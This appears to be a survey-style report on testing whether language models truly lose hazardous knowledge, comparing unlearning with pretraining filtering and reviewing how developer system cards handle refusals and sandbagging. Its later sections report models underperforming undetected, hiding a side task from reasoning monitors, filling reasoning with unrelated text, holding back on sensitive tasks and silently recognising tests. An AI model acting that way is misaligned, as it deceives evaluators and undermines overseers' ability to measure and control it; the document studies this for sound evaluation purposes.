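Adaptive-RMU lost 50 points on computer security, which left it near chance across the whole field. It still looks successful on the two usual measures, which don't cover this loss: its hazard scores are almost the same as gradient ascent's, and its score on unrelated subjects is only 5 points below ATU's. RMU was more precise in biology, where its small losses on the two neighbouring subjects could be noise, but it still lost 24 points on computer security.

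Scores in neighbouring subjects also recovered. In a smaller sample of 40 questions per subject, the Adaptive-RMU model's computer security score rose from 30% to 75% after retraining, so the method had apparently suppressed this harmless subject along with the hazardous one. With so few questions, chance could explain a difference of 15 or 20 points, but not 45.

Ataee and Triantafillou say that control questions from neighbouring subjects should not depend on information the developer wanted to remove, since a wrong answer would then be the intended result. Virology questions probably break this rule, and O'Brien and colleagues left them out of their set of harmless biology questions because virology overlaps heavily with WMDP. College biology is the safer control, so a large drop in that score is better evidence of unwanted damage.

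The original model must also have been able to answer the control questions. If it scored 30% on them before unlearning, its score had little room to fall, so a stable score would show nothing.

Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for damage without asking any questions. For each weight, they estimated how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's predictions on a set of texts. They then calculated how much this pattern of sensitivity had shifted:

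shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

F is the list of squared sensitivities, averaged over the texts, and the double bars denote the overall size of a list. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU shifted the pattern by 7.1% for hazardous texts, 6.0% for neighbouring texts and 0.2% for Wikipedia articles. A method called LoKU shifted it by 14.2%, 14.4% and 12.2%, so it had affected the whole model. The model's scores on unrelated subjects were also at chance.

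The measure was good at spotting a collapsed model but much less useful for judging the effect on neighbouring subjects. With DPO, another of the methods, the shift was more than twice as large for neighbouring texts as for hazardous ones, yet accuracy on the neighbouring questions fell by only 6.6%. Across the 12 methods, the internal and question-based measures of how well a method had kept to its target were essentially uncorrelated, so a tester still has to ask the control questions.

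### Models trained without the hazardous text

The experiments on unlearned models don't include a comparison model that clearly lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues provided one in August 2025 by training models from scratch with and without text on hazardous biology. The models all had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, and were trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens.

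To remove the hazardous text, the team had a language model compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers on the topics covered by WMDP's biology questions. A program then flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong filter discarded every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in a shorter final stage it passed flagged documents to a classifier that could approve harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

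| WMDP biology questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 that models can guess from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

On the 868 guess-resistant questions, the two filtered models scored 8.5 and 9.3 points lower than the unfiltered one. Each difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either one. The difference between the two filters is too small to matter.

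The filtered models showed no sign of general damage. The weak-filter model scored 44.7% on MMLU, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model, and it did slightly better on three tests of common sense and reading. A low hazard score with normal scores elsewhere is the expected result if a model never read about the subject.

But the filtered models still scored about 9 points above chance on the guess-resistant questions, which is far too much to be luck. The filter may have missed some documents, harmless biology may be enough to answer some questions or rule out some options, and the options may still contain clues. In the cloze format, where the model doesn't see the options, the filtered models scored near chance. This suggests much of the excess came from comparing options, although the cloze test is also less sensitive. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on it, only about 11 points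 above chance, which left little room for filtering to lower the score.

The best available example of a model that never learned the material therefore scored about 40% on the full set of biology questions and 34% on the guess-resistant ones. An unlearned model that scores 26% has probably lost more than its hazardous knowledge.

### Was the test format unfamiliar?

Filtering might have lowered the scores by removing many exam-style documents, leaving models that knew the biology but were worse at multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weak-filter models extra training on nearly 99,000 exam questions, after removing any that contained terms from their list.

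| Model | Before exam practice | After exam practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.6% | 45.6% | 2.1 points |
| Weak filter | 33.9% | 35.8% | 2.0 points |

If an unfamiliar format had been holding back the filtered model, practice should have helped it more than the unfiltered one. Both gained about 2 points, and the gap stayed at almost 10 points, so the format doesn't explain the lower score. The check wasn't repeated with the strong filter, but both filters treated the main training stage the same way, so a very different result would be surprising.

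### Retraining filtered and suppressed models

O'Brien and colleagues then compared the filtered models with models whose knowledge was suppressed but still present. They made the suppressed models by applying circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method changes the model's internal activations on hazardous text so that they no longer resemble the originals.

The models with circuit breaking scored lower than the filtered ones on the multiple-choice questions. The team then trained both kinds on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous topics. Scores quickly rose again for the models with circuit breaking but didn't change for the filtered models.

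This is the railway test from the start of the section, and it separates suppression from absence more clearly than any other test in this literature. The articles couldn't have taught the suppressed models the answers, and the filtered models show that ordinary training doesn't raise the score by itself. Ataee and Triantafillou cite 2024 work in which Hu and colleagues had already used harmless data to recover supposedly forgotten knowledge. The advance was to run the same test on models that had never had the knowledge.

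The filtered models also remained substantially resistant to training on hazardous-topic text after about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. This makes it even less likely that the RMU models in the 2026 comparison had learned their subjects from scratch on a small sample of documents, although the models and methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

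Two other results show that a model's hazard score can rise without hidden knowledge. In the first, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous-topic papers with false information, hoping that training filtered models on them would make the models even less knowledgeable. The training often raised their scores instead. False statements can't teach the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit clues in the test.

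In the second, they searched for changes to the models' activations that would produce right answers. These changes worked surprisingly well on filtered models in the multiple-choice format but not in the cloze format, which again suggests that the models were guessing better. A tester who sees a modest rise after retraining on related text should therefore repeat the test without answer options, or run the same retraining on a model that never learned the material.

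### Facts supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use facts given in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

Many current models can search the web, so a filtered model could find documents containing the material it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with the same search tool could find those documents without the model's help. But the model may still make a difficult paper easier to understand, so a hazard score measured without search tools could understate how much the model helps when it has them.

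The same experiment suggests another way to tell absence from suppression, which is to give the model a passage containing the answer. A model that merely lacks a fact should be able to read it from the passage, and one that can't is probably suppressing or garbling the whole topic. Filtered models that also went through circuit breaking often failed even with the answer in the abstract. Testers would need harmless control passages to rule out poor reading in general. The check also can't show whether a suppressed model has the knowledge, since these models often failed it despite never having learned most of the material.

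### How far the filtering result extends

The filtered models are small and fairly weak. Even the unfiltered version scored about 20 points lower on WMDP's biology questions than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger. None of the models were trained as chatbots, and the team studied only biology. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the harmless science left in its training data, which would make filtering less effective.

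How well filtering works also depends on the list of terms and the classifier. The team deliberately removed too much because they considered it worse to miss a hazardous document than to lose a harmless one. A commercial developer that wanted its model to be useful to medical researchers might choose a narrower filter and leave more hazardous knowledge in the model.

O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so other researchers can use them as controls. Only the developer of a large commercial model could produce a comparable control for it, and would have to pay for a second training run. Outside testers will usually have to rely on what the developer reports about its training data and its own tests.

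## What developers report about refusals and underperformance in their own tests

Large developers publish the results of their own hazard tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They can switch off filters, train a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and compare copies from different stages of training, which outside testers usually can't do. Recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI show that both companies use these methods to deal with refusals, but neither company has shown that it can reliably detect deliberate underperformance.

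### Helpful-only versions and snapshots

If the released version of a model scores 30% on a hazard test and its helpful-only version, trained without refusals, scores 70%, refusals probably explain most of the gap. Developers can also test each of the snapshots they save, which are copies of the model from various points in its training.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that Anthropic tested ordinary and helpful-only snapshots as well as the release candidate, and based its assessment on the highest score. This reduces the effect of a refusal or quirk that lowers one snapshot's score, but the highest score also includes some luck. If four snapshots could each answer half of a 100-question test, the best of them would score about 55% on average. On a hazard test, it is more cautious to overestimate what a model knows than to underestimate it. Taking the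 highest score doesn't help if every snapshot underperforms in the same way.

Testing only the released version can leave the developer with no measurement of what the model can do. Anthropic reports that the released Claude Opus 5 refused a test of running an online influence campaign, which is reassuring but doesn't show whether it could run one. The helpful-only version did the task and fell well short of the ability needed to run a campaign by itself.

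OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for both versions on three new biology tests, in which the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments.

| What the model predicts | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
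| Mutations in an evolving bacterial virus (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The differences between the released and helpful-only versions are small and go in both directions, so refusals probably didn't lower the released version's scores on these tests. A reader could not have ruled that out without the helpful-only scores.

### Two ways of adjusting for refusals

For some other biology tests, OpenAI uses the released version and adjusts the scores afterwards. It finds refusals with probes and counts them as successes, according to the system card, as quoted in the review *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. This adjustment raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 48.4% to 63.5% on TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures.

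If refusals earned nothing in the raw score and full marks in the adjusted one, the difference between the two scores means the model refused about 15% of the questions, or roughly 23. Leaving those out would give a score of 57%.

| Rule for refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 48.4% |
| Leave them out | 57.0% |
| Count them as right | 63.5% |

All three scores are above OpenAI's 36.4% threshold, which a strong human expert would reach, so the conclusion is the same whichever rule is used.

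Counting refusals as successes gives an upper limit on what a model could have scored, which is useful when trying to rule out a danger. But it is a poor way to compare models. Suppose two models each get 60% of the questions they attempt right. One never refuses, so it scores 60%. The other refuses a fifth of the questions, so its raw score is 48% but its adjusted score is 68%, which makes the more cautious model look more capable. According to the review, the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores may be artifacts of this scoring method.

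SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version of Astra for OpenAI, left refused questions out of its scores instead. On WCB, one of its tests, Astra scored 61.6% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. The lower score could reflect a real decline, or the two models may have refused different questions and so been scored on different sets of questions. A refusal count for each model would help readers judge.

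### Anthropic's search for sandbagging

Testing a helpful-only version addresses refusals, but that version could still give wrong answers on purpose. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 by randomly sampling 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each transcript for sandbagging, which included refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or any sign of considering these. It also scored each one for anything strange or concerning. A researcher then reviewed every transcript with a sandbagging score above zero or a concern score of at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

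The company also looked for tasks on which the model got worse during training, since a tendency to sandbag might develop partway through. It flagged a task if the 30th percentile of an earlier snapshot's scores was higher than the 70th percentile of a later snapshot's. Eight of about 200 tasks met this condition:

| Tasks | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| Two on AI research | Scores were near the ceiling, and the tasks were easy to game |
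| Three on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | Later snapshots refused more, while the helpful-only snapshot didn't refuse and scored highly |
| One on cybersecurity | A quirk in how the model behaved in short contexts |
| Two more on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | Not clear, but probably harmless variation in behaviour |

The three tasks with more refusals show why it helps to have both kinds of snapshot. Someone with only the later ordinary snapshots would have seen low scores on dangerous subjects and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability. The last two tasks are the most relevant to sandbagging, because scores fell even though refusals were rare. Anthropic describes its investigation of them as cursory. The method would also miss a model that underperformed equally in every snapshot, because its scores would not decline.

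In a third check, Anthropic weakened the model's internal signals of being tested while it answered ordinary biology questions. If the model held back whenever it recognised a test, its score should have risen. Anthropic found no evidence of sandbagging, but this is weak reassurance, because when Nguyen and colleagues steered a model they knew was underperforming, they recovered little of its lost accuracy.

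### Intentions that the model doesn't write down

The transcript check depends heavily on the model writing down its intentions. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" if the model never mentions it, but thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes saying so.

If that assumption holds, 1,000 transcripts are enough to catch widespread sandbagging. If a model sandbagged in all of them and stated its intention in 1%, and the grader noticed every statement, the chance of finding nothing would be about one in 23,000. But if the model sandbagged on only one of 200 tasks, an evenly spread sample would contain about five transcripts of that task, and the chance of finding nothing would be 95%.

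The Opus 4.6 card also contains evidence against relying on such statements. In another test, Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time.

OpenAI reports a more worrying result: when told to underperform, GPT-6 Astra could do so without being caught, even by monitors built to detect sandbagging. OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In one example, Astra was told to think about something other than the question. It filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and still answered correctly.

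These experiments mostly measure what models can do when instructed, so they don't show that Opus 4.6 or Astra hides its abilities in ordinary tests. OpenAI found that Astra doesn't seem able to hide reasoning that it needs to complete a task. That limit does little to prevent a model from hiding knowledge on a multiple-choice test, because a model that already knows the answer needs hardly any reasoning to pick a wrong one.

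Anthropic also doesn't describe running its transcript grader on transcripts from a model known to sandbag, so readers of the card can't tell how many cases the grader would miss. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, reading transcripts failed to expose a model that had learned to underperform on most of its tests.

### What helpful-only training leaves behind

A helpful-only model is a clean control only if it doesn't refuse, tries its best and is otherwise as capable as the released model. Anthropic's next major check found small departures from this. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, reports on 2,440 transcripts, including 1,700 from a helpful-only version answering biology questions. Claude Mythos Preview graded the transcripts and flagged nine for human review.

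Eight of the nine came from the helpful-only version. In six, the model considered refusing and then decided to make a proper attempt. In the other two, it wrote that it would not try too hard on the most sensitive part of the task. That is less than 0.5% of the helpful-only transcripts, and Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was small. The model usually did the work even when it voiced doubts, and it tended to point out the weaknesses of its answers.

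The two cases of holding back still matter because both occurred on a test where the model did poorly. The test involved evading the safety checks that companies apply to DNA orders, and the model produced workable designs for only 2 of 10 targets. Anthropic notes that models make similar compromises just to complete the task, so the stated reluctance may not have lowered the score. But a reader can't treat the low score as a pure measure of ability, even though it came from a helpful-only model.

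Other helpful-only models have larger problems. Researchers who compared five of them in 2026 found that the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the ordinary version on an arithmetic test where a high score would interfere with a goal in the prompt. The ordinary version often identified the situation as a test and rejected the premise, whereas the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. Training that removes refusals can therefore make sandbagging more likely, at least when the prompt gives the model a reason to score low.

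The same researchers measured censorship in models based on Qwen, which avoid subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. They counted an answer as censored if the model refused or gave the government's framing.

| Model, with reasoning switched on | Refused | Gave the government's framing | Total censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.0% | 72.5% | 93.5% |
| The same model, modified not to refuse | 0.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
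| Jinx-32B, a helpful-only model based on Qwen3 | 5.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |

Modifying Qwen3.5 eliminated its refusals but didn't make its answers more informative, so a tester who counted only refusals would have judged the change a complete success. This result concerned political censorship rather than hazardous knowledge, but a helpful-only model might similarly answer every question on a hazard test and still repeat evasive or misleading answers from its earlier training.

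The helpful-only version may also come from an earlier stage of training than the released model. Anthropic (2026) reports using such an earlier version for many of the biology tests of Mythos 5 and considered it representative. If the model kept improving after that point, the helpful-only score would be somewhat too low.

### Low scores with other explanations

Even a cooperative model can lose marks because of how it writes. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 that Anthropic uses as its benchmark for notable ability. Two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, had passed it with 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded. It doesn't regard the lower score as a real loss of ability. This is similar to a format failure, although the answers were readable.

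The GPT-6 Astra card reports that Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0% on an older test of protein binding, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each problem had five candidates and only one was correct, so naming one at random would be right about 20% of the time. The models weren't told how many candidates were correct, and may usually have named none or several. The main flaw OpenAI highlights would have raised scores, not lowered them, because a variable name revealed that only one candidate was correct. OpenAI is retiring the test, and the zero is best treated as uninterpretable.

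### Claude Fable 5 and answers from a weaker model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 is the public product and has extra filters for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. When a filter blocks a request, the outcome depends on how the user reached the model:

- In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to the latest Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and the app tells the user.
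- Through the main programming interface, the request is blocked by default and the reply gives a reason. Developers can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.
- In some other Claude products, the switch is automatic, and the software records it as a separate event.

Two testers could therefore ask Fable 5 the same questions and get different scores, even with the same scoring rule. When a weaker model answers the blocked questions, the score is a mixture:

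A = (1 − f)a + fb

Here f is the share of questions passed on, a is Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answers, and b is the weaker model's accuracy on the rest. If the tester counts blocked questions as wrong, the second term disappears. On an ordinary test f may be close to zero, but on a hazard test it could be close to 1 because the filters target those subjects, and the score would then mostly reflect Opus 4.8's accuracy.

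On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable 5's score was almost 38 points lower when blocked questions counted as failures than when Opus 4.8's answers were included. If both scores come from the same set of answers, Opus 4.8 gave about 40% of the correct ones. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also reports that Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered without help. That comparison is fairer to the model but leaves out the blocked questions.

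Anthropic states in the card which of the two products it used for each test, and explains that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because of the switch. Mythos 5, without those filters, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development.

Fable 5's score indicates what an ordinary user can get from the product if the filters hold, while Mythos 5's score matters if someone gets around the filters or steals the weights. Anthropic judges that a sophisticated, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing the unfiltered biological abilities if it made a determined attempt.

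### Comparing what developers publish

The system cards differ in how they handle refusals and look for underperformance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a smaller version of the transcript check, in which none of the 800 transcripts scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. One transcript from the helpful-only version stood out for a format failure in a hazard test, where the model made a badly formed tool call and then wrote gibberish.

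| Model | Treatment of refusals | Evidence on underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Uses helpful-only snapshots and takes the highest score | No explicit sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts; two declines without a clear cause |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uses a helpful-only version for tests prone to refusals | Nine of 2,440 transcripts flagged, including two of holding back |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Uses a helpful-only version for tests prone to refusals | No sign of sandbagging in 800 transcripts |
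| GPT-6 Astra | Uses helpful-only versions for some tests and counts refusals as right in others | Can underperform undetected when told to |

The Mythos 5.1 result is slightly less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into words and found that an early snapshot sometimes seemed to recognise a test without saying so. In one simulated conversation, the tool's output repeatedly described the exchange as a graded exercise, although neither side had mentioned grading. The model behaved well in that conversation, but the transcript alone would not have shown that it might have recognised a test.

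Reports that use WMDP also differ in how they handle refusals. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives the share of questions refused alongside the accuracy, so readers can see that refusals barely affected the scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* bases its WMDP chemistry score on the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, a method that can't record a refusal. An accuracy figure without a refusal count or scoring method is much harder to interpret, because refusals alone may have pushed it below a threshold like the 65% in xAI's draft policy.

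### What a report needs to state

A reader can interpret a low hazard score only if the developer also reports:

- Which version it tested and which filters were on, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights but score very differently on cybersecurity.
- How many answers came from another model. For Fable 5, this should accompany every score that includes answers from Opus 4.8.
- How many questions the model refused and how the scorer marked them. OpenAI publishes raw and adjusted scores for TroubleshootingBench, but SecureBio's scores for Astra appear in the card without refusal rates.
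- How many replies were unreadable. Anthropic's single case of gibberish came from a sample of transcripts, which isn't a count for each test.
- How often the helpful-only version refused or held back, and which stage of training it came from. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 is a good example.
- Which snapshot earned the published score and how the others did, because Anthropic's rule of taking the highest score can hide a decline.
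- Why a score is lower than an earlier model's. Anthropic gives a reason for the lower virology score of Mythos 5, whereas OpenAI gives none alongside Astra's zero on protein binding.
- How often its check for underperformance catches a model known to sandbag. Anthropic's descriptions of its three transcript checks don't include this figure.
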